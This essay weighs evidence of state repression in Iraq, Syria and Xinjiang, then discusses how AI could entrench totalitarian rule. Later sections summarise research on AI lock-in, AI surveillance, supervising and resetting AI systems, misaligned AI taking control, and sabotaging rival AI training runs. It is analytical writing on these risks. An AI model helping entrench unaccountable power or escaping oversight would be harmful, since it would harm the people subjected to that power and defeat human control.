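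The cyanide theory suited American policy. Washington had favoured Iraq for six years as a barrier against revolutionary Iran and had given it billions of dollars in loan guarantees and other credits. Hiltermann concluded from interviews and declassified papers that the Pentagon had invented the story, and that the State Department had told its diplomats to press it on allies without discussing the details. The Trench suggests that the United States may also have been motivated by wanting a UN arms embargo on Iran, which it was unlikely to get while Iran looked like the victim. Some analysts may have sincerely believed the theory, but their government had good reason not to examine it closely.

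The Security Council took seven weeks to condemn the attack on Halabja, and its resolution did not assign blame. A bill to punish Iraq stalled in the US House of Representatives, partly because farming interests wanted to protect subsidised exports, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson told the German broadcaster DW. Iraq kept using gas until after the Iran-Iraq war had ended. In 2003, a later US administration cited Halabja in its case for invading Iraq and blamed only Saddam Hussein for the attack.

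During a failed uprising in March 1991, Kurds stormed government offices across northern Iraq and took the files of the secret police, military intelligence and the ruling Ba'ath Party. About 18 tons of these files, or some four million pages, later went to the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Bureaucracy of Repression* explains how researchers interpreted them. Iraqi officials seldom wrote openly about gas, preferring "special attacks" and "special ammunition". The researchers worked out what these terms meant by matching reports of special attacks with survivors' accounts of gas attacks in the same places. Some documents also made the meaning clear, such as one recording that a Kurdish party had bought 500 gas masks as a precaution against special attacks.

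According to one military-intelligence document, Iraqi planes and artillery had killed about 2,000 Iranians and "agents of Iran" around Halabja. Another referred to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". In *Saddam Hussein's role in the gassing of Halabja*, Palkki and Rubin (2021) found no mention of an Iranian gas attack on the town. This absence matters because Iraqi intelligence recorded such accusations, including in an April 1987 file about Iranian use of chemical weapons against Iraqi troops. Officers who recorded those incidents are unlikely to have ignored a far larger one.

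Iraq called the files forgeries, and the Kurds who supplied them had a motive to forge some. But most of the pages would not have helped an accuser. At least a third covered routine matters such as holidays and promotions, and about half recorded investigations without any evidence of a crime. Copies of the most incriminating orders turned up in boxes from different places, filed by date among related letters. Forgers would also have had very little time, because Iraqi forces did not leave most of the region until late October 1991, and Western visitors saw enormous stores of files there in November. Human Rights Watch still warned that Iraqi officers exaggerated their successes. It treated the files as good evidence of what leaders had ordered, and used them alongside testimony and forensic work to establish what happened.

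Physical proof that Iraq had used chemical weapons against its own people came from Birjinni, a village of about thirty houses. Villagers said that Iraqi planes had bombed it on 25 August 1988, after the war with Iran had ended, so nobody could blame Iranian gunners. In June 1992 investigators took soil from four bomb craters and sent it to Porton Down, the British government's chemical-defence laboratory. Samples from two craters contained mustard gas or its breakdown products. Samples from the other two contained isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which forms when sarin reacts with water and which the chemists considered unique to sarin. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) names everyone who held the sealed bags in the eight months before a chemist opened them, because any gap in that record would have allowed Iraq to allege tampering.

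*Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* reports that the same laboratory found no trace of gas in soil from Halabja and two other sites. This did little to clear Iraq, because nerve agents break down quickly, and after several years a test is likely to work only on soil from a heavily contaminated spot. The Birjinni result proved that Iraq had dropped nerve gas on Kurdish villagers and lied about it. It could not prove what had happened at Halabja five months earlier, but it made the survivors of Halabja more credible. Middle East Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* recorded forty chemical attacks on Kurdish targets between April 1987 and August 1988, so Halabja was also part of a pattern.

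Evidence of intent came from orders and recordings. In June 1987 the Ba'ath Party's northern office, under Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, ordered the execution of everyone aged 15 to 70 whom troops arrested in areas closed to civilians. Later letters show that some commanders hesitated and headquarters had to repeat the order. Human Rights Watch's *Chemical Ali in His Own Words* describes tapes of party meetings, which Kurds took from government offices and al-Majid's home. On one tape he says of villagers who refuse to leave, ["I will kill them all with chemical weapons!"] JURIST's *Court tapes reveal Saddam discussed using chemical weapons to ‘exterminate thousands’* (2007) reported that prosecutors in Baghdad played recordings of Saddam and al-Majid discussing gas in January 2007. An Iraqi court sentenced al-Majid to death for Halabja in 2010.

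Saddam's personal responsibility is harder to establish. He was hanged for a different massacre before the court ruled on Halabja, and Palkki and Rubin found no direct proof that he had explicitly ordered the attack. According to *Saddam Hussein's gassing of the Kurds* (Alvira, 2022), an FBI interrogator reported that Saddam had called the decision his own, while a CIA officer reported that he had flatly denied it. Saddam punished none of the officers involved and later decorated men who had run the wider campaign against the Kurds. Palkki and Rubin conclude that he created an environment in which his subordinates considered gassing Kurds permissible and even desirable. The lack of a written order does not clear him, because subordinates who know what their leader wants may not need one.

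### Syria after 2013

In July 2012, early in the civil war, a spokesman for Syria's Foreign Ministry acknowledged that the government had chemical weapons but said it would use them only against foreign aggression. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations.

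The UN team investigating the August 2013 attack in Ghouta, Syria, tested soil, rocket parts and survivors' blood. Within a month, it reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had been used to deliver sarin. Estimates of the number of deaths ranged from a French minimum of 281 to an American count of 1,429. The team's mandate allowed it to say whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

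The UN report on the 2013 sarin attack in Ghouta, Syria, published the angles at which some of the rockets had struck. Outside analysts, including Human Rights Watch, traced two of these lines back and found that they crossed at a Republican Guard base about nine kilometres away. Weapons specialists later calculated that one of the two types of rocket could fly only two or three kilometres, so it could not have come from the base. Other investigators replied that government troops also held ground within the shorter range, so the case against the government survived without the evidence of the crossing lines.

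Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Attacks continued, mostly with chlorine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent a fact-finding mission, but it too had no mandate to name a culprit. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible. It blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate. OPCW members responded in June 2018 by tasking the organisation itself with identifying perpetrators. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) covers the follow-up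 to that decision.

The OPCW team that does this work applies the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". It needs enough reliable and consistent evidence to persuade a reasonable person that something happened, but it does not have to exclude every other explanation. The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase for the evidence judges need to issue an arrest warrant. It requires "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. So the OPCW's findings can justify sanctions against a state even when they fall well short of the proof needed to convict a general.

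Official bodies investigated only a fraction of the reported chemical attacks in Syria. The best-known wider count is *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. They examined 498 reports, judged 336 credible and attributed about 98 per cent of those to the government. They necessarily had less evidence for each attack than a full investigation would. They often relied on how the chemical was delivered to attribute an attack, since the rebels had no helicopters from which to drop chlorine cylinders. Even if a few dozen cases are wrong, the overall finding would hardly change.

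The most bitter dispute concerns Douma, where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged the attack. OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks later and eventually reported reasonable grounds to believe that a chemical containing chlorine had been used. In an assessment that later leaked, the inspector Ian Henderson argued that two gas cylinders at the site had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The OPCW answered that Henderson had not been a full member of the mission and had not seen all its evidence.

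In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma, Syria, in 2018, killing 43 people. It based this on 66 witness statements, 70 samples and new modelling of the damage. The team also considered the theory that the attack was staged and found no solid support for it. The team's account is the better supported of the two. But the OPCW had handled disagreement among its inspectors badly. The public learned of the dispute from leaks, so critics could present a leaked memo as a truth the organisation had suppressed.

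After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained access to places it had concealed. Al-Bab (2025) reported that 19 questions about Syria's original chemical weapons declaration were still unresolved. In March 2025 an OPCW team examined five sites, including some that Assad's officials had never disclosed (Levant News, *Damascus Reveals Secret Chemical Weapons Sites of Previous Regime*, 2025). Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reported in January 2026 that more than 100 sites might have been involved beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Teams had visited 19 places by then, only four of them on the declared list.

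Syria's envoy to the OPCW gave a slightly higher figure of 23 suspected sites. He said inspectors had also collected more than 6,000 documents and over 30 samples and interviewed at least nine witnesses, Ammon News reported. Arab News' *Secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes complicate removal of Assad-era chemical weapons* gives reasons why the work is slow. It was still going on in May 2026, when the OPCW issued *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*.

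Evidence that has emerged since Assad's fall concerns capability more than responsibility, and strengthens the suspicion that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was seriously incomplete. Documents may eventually show who gave orders, though Alvira reports Palkki and Rubin's warning that Iraq's example should lower expectations of finding a full paper trail. French judges acted without one, issuing a warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the 2013 attacks. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had still been head of state when it was issued, and the judges then issued another.

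### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, use a computer system called the *Integrated Joint Operations Platform*, which combines data about residents and flags people it rates as potentially threatening. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform, then reverse engineered it to find out what its code does. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* reported that Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, helped.

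Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) found that a Chinese police app directed officers towards 36 types of people. The app prompted officers to record whether someone used the back door instead of the front, avoided the neighbours or used an unusual amount of electricity. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A search for criminals would not easily explain these criteria, so the code is evidence of intent as well as capability. The code cannot show how often officers recorded this information or what happened to the people they wrote about.

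Leaked files can show whether a surveillance system led to detentions. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published several from China, including a police bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week, a police surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention. The bulletin is unusually direct evidence that the platform's output led to detention, although it covers only one week and one part of the region.

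A larger leak, the Xinjiang Police Files, appeared in 2022. An anonymous hacker had copied internal speeches, camp security rules and photographs of more than 2,800 detainees from police computers, and passed them to the researcher Adrian Zenz. Journalists checked the data embedded in the photographs and found relatives abroad who recognised some of the faces. Zenz calculated from the files that one county had detained about 12 per cent of its ethnic minority adults. The files share some of what made the Iraqi archive convincing, such as a mass of routine paperwork that a forger would have had little reason to invent. But they come mainly from two counties, and nobody outside China can compare them with the originals.

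Satellite images can reveal detention camps. In 2020 the journalists Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek noticed that China's Baidu Maps blanked out certain places in Xinjiang. They looked up those places in other satellite images and identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute counted over 380 suspected facilities. China objects that Western governments help fund the institute, which is a fair reason for caution, but anyone can buy satellite images and check the coordinates. A more serious limitation is that images of walls and watchtowers do not show how many people are inside a compound or whether it is still in use.

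No one has been able to count the detainees directly, so the familiar figure of one million is an extrapolation. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy network, interviewed eight Uyghur villagers from Kashgar prefecture in 2018, estimated that about 10 per cent of the people in their villages were in camps, and applied that rate to the whole region. Eight villages in one heavily policed prefecture are a poor sample. Zenz started with a table that an exile television station had broadcast and that was said to be a leaked police document. It listed 892,329 detainees in most of the region's counties, and he added an estimate for the rest. His method is sounder if the table is genuine, which is hard to confirm. Rajagopalan and her colleagues later used floor areas and Chinese prison-building standards to estimate that the compounds had room for about a million people, but this doesn't show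 how many they actually held.

These methods have different faults, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the estimates, though weaker than if the researchers had not known one another's results. An estimate of hundreds of thousands of detainees seems secure, and a million is plausible. According to China's own statistics, prosecutors in Xinjiang charged 540,826 people between 2017 and 2021, a total that includes people charged with ordinary crimes.

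In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang, China, which drew on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in detention facilities there. The office found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention at least between 2017 and 2019 and said this might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not confirm the total number of detainees.

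China first denied that re-education camps existed, then described them as vocational schools that protected people from extremism, and in December 2019 announced that all the trainees had graduated. It answered the UN office's assessment with more than a hundred pages attributing the findings to lies by anti-China forces. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment. As after Halabja, many governments had interests unrelated to the evidence. The UN office said in August 2024 that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in force. Independent investigators have never had free access to the region.

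### Measuring repression when monitors look harder

Repression is hard to compare across decades because monitoring changes too, and a country's record can get worse simply because more people are watching. The world saw pictures of the dead at Halabja only after Iran brought foreign reporters there, whereas videos from Ghouta were online within hours.

Researchers often measure repression by having coders score each government from the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. These scores showed little improvement over several decades. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that this was misleading, because the reports had become more thorough and had adopted a broader definition of abuse.

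In a simplified version of his model, let $\theta$ be how well a government really treats people and $\alpha_t$ the strictness of monitors in year $t$. The probability of a good rating is

$$P(\text{good rating}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \alpha_t)}}.$$

Suppose that in 1980 $\theta$ is 0 and strictness is −1. The chance of a good rating is then 73 per cent. By 2010 the government has improved and $\theta$ is 0.5, but strictness has also risen to 0.5, so the chance has fallen to 50 per cent. An analyst who assumed that strictness was still −1 would conclude that $\theta$ had fallen from 0 to −1, when it had risen.

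The annual ratings alone cannot separate changes in government behavior from changes in how strictly monitors judge it, so Fariss added lists of massacres, genocides and political executions. These lists draw on many sources, and scholars revise them as new evidence appears. He assumed that the standard for inclusion stayed the same over time. If recorded killings fall while the annual ratings stay flat, under his model this indicates that the monitors have become stricter. With this correction, the estimates show that average respect for people's physical safety has improved since about 1980.

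David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement in Fariss's model comes almost entirely from the lists of mass killings. If a government killed fewer opponents but tortured or imprisoned more of them, the switch could appear as progress in the model. Fariss replied with further tests in support of his result. His general point about changing standards is convincing, but the size of the correction depends on assuming that killing and less visible abuse tend to fall together. Surveillance could weaken that connection, because a government that can identify its opponents early has less need to kill them.

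### Why surveillance is harder to verify than gas

The soil at Birjinni still contained traces of sarin after four years, and the Iraqi government could not have removed them without knowing which craters to dig up. By contrast, when a computer flags someone, the record of that decision is on the government's own machines, where an official can alter or delete it. Cameras and prisons are visible, but they don't show misuse as clearly as a nerve-gas bomb in a village does, because a camera looks the same whether the police use it to find a murderer or a dissident.

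Newer AI could also make the software less useful as evidence. The Xinjiang app contained lists of suspicious types of people and behaviour, which investigators could read once they had a copy. A system that learns from past arrests may contain no such list, only numerical settings that nobody can easily interpret. Investigators would have to test it on many invented profiles and see which it flagged, and they could not do that if the model ran on a police server and sent officers only names. Responsibility would also be harder to establish, because the official who ordered the system, the engineers who trained it and the officer who made the arrest could each blame the others.

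Deterrence is hard to detect because when surveillance frightens someone out of joining a protest, there is no body, no prisoner and often no witness, since the person may never tell anyone. Quiet streets may mean that people are afraid or that they are content. Xu faced this difficulty when trying to explain why, by 2017, Chinese counties with street cameras no longer had more political prisoners than other counties.

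Researchers can sometimes detect what people have stopped doing, as Beraja and colleagues did with data on protests and the weather. Jonathon Penney found in a 2016 study that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Both studies relied on records that the government did not control, and Penney's also relied on a known date when people learned they might be watched. A government that censors the news and keeps its systems secret can deny researchers both. If fear then reduced arrests and killings, a model like Fariss's would show an improvement in human rights.

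## How repression in one country could become a danger to the world

Under Enver Hoxha, who ruled from 1944 to 1985, Albania sealed its borders, outlawed religion and sent tens of thousands of people to prisons and labour camps. This repression endangered few people outside the country. Repression like Hoxha's is a grave wrong even if it never spreads, but it becomes a global risk only under further conditions. The regime might go on to conquer other countries, or find a way to rule forever, over either the whole world or only its own part. It might pass its methods on to other governments. Or its rivals might start a war because they fear what it will do next. These routes depend on different assumptions, so a good argument against one may not apply to the others.

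### Conquest by a regime that is secure at home

Rulers who fear their own people have reasons to avoid large wars. Troops fighting abroad cannot put down an uprising at home, and conscripts and taxpayers may turn on a government that asks too much of them, as Russians did in 1917. A government that could fight with machines, without conscripts and with few willing officers, would lose these reasons for caution. For this to lead to conquest, the regime would also have to want foreign territory, hold a decisive military technology, and keep its lead until it had defeated or intimidated its rivals.

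Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, notes that the Mongols once controlled about 20 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people, and the British Empire about a quarter of both. Britain had a parliament and a wide electorate when its empire was at its largest, so a state can conquer large territories without first repressing its own people. Clare also observes that for almost fifty years hardly any government openly tried to seize large territories, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes this less reassuring.

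Security at home makes it easier for a regime to attack other countries but does not give it a reason to. The economist Bryan Caplan compares Hitler, Stalin and Mao in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao were just as secure but far less expansionist. Fear of the public can also cause wars. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly to win back support at home, and a regime with nothing to fear from its citizens would not need to do that.

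Caplan also doubts that any state could keep the necessary lead. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. The objection is weaker if AI also speeds up weapons production, because the monopoly then has to last only until other countries can no longer catch up. A rival that stole an AI model would still need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

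### Lock-in under a single world regime

A *totalitarian* regime tries to control nearly every part of life, usually through a single party, an official ideology and police terror. By Caplan's account, such regimes killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. In the Soviet Union and China, totalitarian rule softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors chose to kill and imprison fewer people.

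In Caplan's view, these systems failed when top officials lost faith in them, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the explanation that the systems failed because they did not work, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. A regime can shut out knowledge of life in freer countries, as North Korea has tried to do, but it then also shuts out the ideas it needs to keep up with its neighbours, who may one day be strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without that risk because it would have no neighbours.

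The historical evidence for this account is thin. Caplan concedes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one observation. But his account identifies what a permanent regime would have to overcome: outside rivals, resistance at home, and successors who do not share the old leader's aims. 80,000 Hours uses a similar list.

With a large enough lead in AI, a regime could defeat its rivals and then watch them for signs that they were catching up. AI surveillance could expose resistance before it grew, and automated forces could crush whatever the surveillance missed. Caplan, writing before modern AI, thought better surveillance of the public would add little, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the threat to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party who might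 one day lead it. He imagined that future regimes would look for such people with brain scans or genetic tests, or would keep one leader alive indefinitely.

An AI system that outlived the leader and kept pursuing his goals would make the choice of a human successor much less important. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the fullest account of how this could work in *AGI and Lock-in*. They claim that if AGI existed, and most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, that institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years.

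The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by keeping several copies of the data and regularly restoring the version that most copies share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong before the next check, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies would have to be far enough apart that a single fire or earthquake could not reach them all.

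Someone would also have to apply the old goals to new situations, and a written constitution often leaves room for argument about what its founders would have wanted. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole artificial mind that understands the founders' aims and starting a fresh copy for each hard case, so that its views would have had no time to change. The institution could brief several copies differently and see whether they reached the same decision.

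The AI systems doing the daily work would have to learn from experience, which might gradually change their values. The institution could reset them often, test them in simulated crises and have other systems supervise them. If a line of philosophical argument kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid anyone to pursue it.

Finally, the institution would have to stop people from overthrowing it. AI workers would produce its energy and weapons, so a general strike would not hurt it, and other AI systems could watch every person if necessary. According to the report, renting chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, constant human-level surveillance would cost about 88,000 dollars a year per person, or about 700 trillion dollars a year for eight billion people, roughly seven times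 the world's annual output at the time. Watching everyone this way would therefore require much cheaper computing. If the price fell by a factor of a hundred, the cost would be about 7 trillion dollars a year, which a much richer world could afford. Finnveden and colleagues also think that much less surveillance might be enough, as long as it prevented people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

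The weakest part of this argument is *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their makers' intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, and that they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. Hacking is their main source of uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, because one successful attack might do more damage where a single institution controls everything. They also expect that AI, rather than any human regime, may end up in control if developers never solve alignment but keep building more capable systems. That outcome would also be bad, but it would not be permanent rule by a dictator.

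Holden Karnofsky used lock-in as part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but it argues that lock-in is feasible and only briefly discusses whether anyone would want it. It also assumes an institution that is already dominant, so the doubts about conquest apply here too.

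A ruler who hesitated to hand power to a machine that even he could no longer correct could still entrench his system in stages. Finnveden and colleagues point out that he could first make it stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to extend it to a few centuries. There might be no single moment when opponents could see that the system was about to become permanent.

### Several permanent dictatorships

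Repression could become permanent even without a world government. In Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian powers divide the world and fight an endless war. Caplan thinks such a world could be more stable than the twentieth century was, because officials would see the same poverty and misery in every country and have no better society to compare with their own. Each regime would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones.

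Clare describes a scenario in which a totalitarian government in a single large state uses AI and surveillance to entrench its rule over its own people indefinitely, while the rest of the world goes on as before. The government could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. 80,000 Hours suggests that this scenario may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

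On this route, a regime must overcome internal resistance and the problem of succession, but it can keep foreign powers out without having to defeat them, which nuclear weapons already make possible. The arsenals that make it hard for one state to dominate all the others would also protect each dictator from outside intervention, including any attempt to rescue his population.

Contact with other countries could still break up such an arrangement. Caplan argues that an isolated regime will fall behind its freer neighbours, which will eventually overwhelm it. He also thinks that the more independent countries there are, the more likely one is to liberalise and make the others look bad. AI might weaken this argument by helping a government acquire foreign technology without letting many people travel abroad, and by coming up with some of the ideas that an isolated society would otherwise lack.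 A regime with a secure nuclear deterrent might also fall far behind without anyone daring to remove it.

A less extreme dictatorship might be more durable. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes, which leave people considerable private and economic freedom, have lasted far longer than totalitarian ones. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so they can allow enough foreign contact to keep up with other countries without demoralising their officials. If such a government also had automated policing, it might not need to seal its borders or terrorise most of its population. It would be less cruel than Stalin's rule, but its citizens might have even less chance of removing it.

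Whether one of these outcomes counts as a catastrophe for humanity as a whole depends on what survives elsewhere. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future. A terrible period that left such a future possible would be a dark age instead. By this test, one permanently repressive country among many free ones might not be an existential catastrophe, even if a billion people lived in it.

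### How likely is permanent world totalitarianism?

Clare's first published estimate for a totalitarian regime that controls the world indefinitely was about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied three guesses:

- a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will at some point give whoever controls it a decisive edge;
- a 3 per cent chance that the state which gets there first is already totalitarian or turns totalitarian afterwards;
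- a 1 per cent chance that this state can use AI to make its rule perpetual.

The product is 0.003 per cent, or 1 in 33,000. 80,000 Hours later revised the article in response to feedback, and the current version gives a risk about a hundred times higher. It puts the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25 per cent, the chance that a leader or group tries it at 25 per cent, and the chance of success at 5 per cent. The combined risk is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330, over roughly the next century.

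| Version | Technology allows it | A regime obtains or tries it | It succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) |
| First estimate, success raised | 10% | 3% | 50% | 0.15% (1 in 670) |
| Current estimate | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% (1 in 320) |
| Current estimate, attempt raised | 25% | 75% | 5% | 0.94% (1 in 110) |

Both of the higher figures are worth considering. The first estimate's 1 per cent chance of success applies to a state that already has a decisive edge, and Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably preserve itself. If success at that stage is as likely as not, the overall risk is fifty times higher. In the current estimate, 25 per cent seems low for the chance that anyone tries. Clare's own article describes how North Korea's founder, Kim Il-Sung, received transfusions of young people's blood to try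 to live longer, and how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on life extension, with little result. Leaders like these would probably not ignore a method that worked. However, success could be less likely than 5 per cent, because it requires both gaining a decisive advantage over rivals and making the regime permanent.

Caplan's 5 per cent estimate is for a different event, in which a totalitarian world government emerges during the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5 per cent per century, which is 170 times Clare's first estimate but less than twice his current one. In the earlier version of its article, 80,000 Hours called Caplan's figure much too high because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate includes any such government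 that lasts at least a thousand years, even if it eventually ends.

Caplan puts the overall risk at 5 per cent, but his estimate depends heavily on whether the world comes under one government. He puts the risk at only 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world government. He expects any such government to begin democratically, perhaps because countries unite against shared dangers such as environmental damage, and to become totalitarian later. He considers it implausible that one state will use AI to conquer the rest, so his 5 per cent is little evidence for that fear.

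Clare himself wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) that the chance was "much less than 1%". None of these numbers comes from data, and the hundredfold change between versions of the same calculation shows how uncertain they are. They are useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks AI will quickly give one state a decisive advantage, and that this state could easily keep its power, will get a much higher estimate than someone who doubts either claim.

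David Althaus, who studies the risks from malevolent leaders, objected to the first estimate on different grounds. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future, but he thought the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a substantial part of it was considerably higher, perhaps more than 1 per cent. Clare had argued that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus answered that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War, and that they already control roughly 20 to 25 per cent of the world's economy.

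Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such regimes permanently rule a fifth of humanity. The expected share of humanity under permanent repression is then 0.2 per cent, more than sixty times the share implied by Clare's first estimate and about two-thirds of the share implied by his current one. This comparison ignores the help that people in free countries might someday give to those living under repression, whereas under a world regime there would be no free countries left to help. Even so, an estimate that covers only world domination probably leaves out a large part of the danger.

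### Export and imitation

A regime can also affect other countries by selling them its surveillance tools. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja and three co-authors examined 1,636 deals with buyers in 136 countries. They found 201 deals in which Chinese companies exported facial recognition and 128 in which American companies did.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such bias in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technologies from China. This makes it less likely that weakly democratic countries just buy more Chinese technology of all kinds, or more AI regardless of where it comes from. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers'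 political institutions.

The study does not show that the imports caused that decline. A government that has decided to suppress its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. If China had refused to sell, the government might have found another supplier or hired more informers. The pattern in years of unrest resembles the one inside China, where local authorities bought facial recognition after protests, but the evidence about the effects is much better for China.

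In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic. According to the files, the company had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Pakistan's earlier national firewall had used equipment from Sandvine, then a Canadian company, before Geedge replaced it. The leak is good evidence that one company exported a system much like China's own, though for internet censorship rather than facial recognition. Pakistan's earlier firewall also suggests that its government wanted this technology before a Chinese company supplied it.

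Democracies also buy and sell AI surveillance technology. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found it in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined. Advanced democracies were more likely than closed autocracies to use it. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. His count includes lawful uses, so it doesn't measure how often governments misuse the technology.

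Exports would become a global risk only if they made many governments harder to remove. The systems sold so far have not clearly done this. In August 2024 protesters overthrew the government of Bangladesh, which had spent years buying foreign surveillance equipment and had shut down the internet during the protests. Future exports could include automated police or military systems that replace people who might refuse to fire. The supplier might also keep control of updates and repairs, which could let it influence its customers or disable their forces. A regime could use that control to extend its power over other countries without invading them.

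Some governments may imitate a repressive regime without buying anything from it. If one state appears to have ended protest while its economy keeps growing, other rulers will want to learn how it did so. Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost confidence in their system when they saw that freer countries did better. By the same reasoning, officials in struggling democracies might lose confidence in theirs if a repressive state did better than their own countries.

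### Preventive attack by frightened rivals

A state that might soon hold a decisive military advantage could provoke a war before it has misused that advantage. Its rivals may think they can stop it now but not in a few years. Its promises of restraint will not reassure them much, because nobody could punish it for breaking them once it held the advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that major powers will sabotage any rival project that comes close to gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly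 corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the project's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They hope the threat alone will discourage states from trying to dominate the others.

The logic is easier to see with some hypothetical numbers. Let $d$ be the chance that the leading state gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, $m$ the chance that it would then subjugate the rival, $s$ the chance that an attack would prevent this, $L$ the rival's loss from subjugation, and $C$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The rival gains from an attack if

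$$s \times d \times m \times L > C.$$

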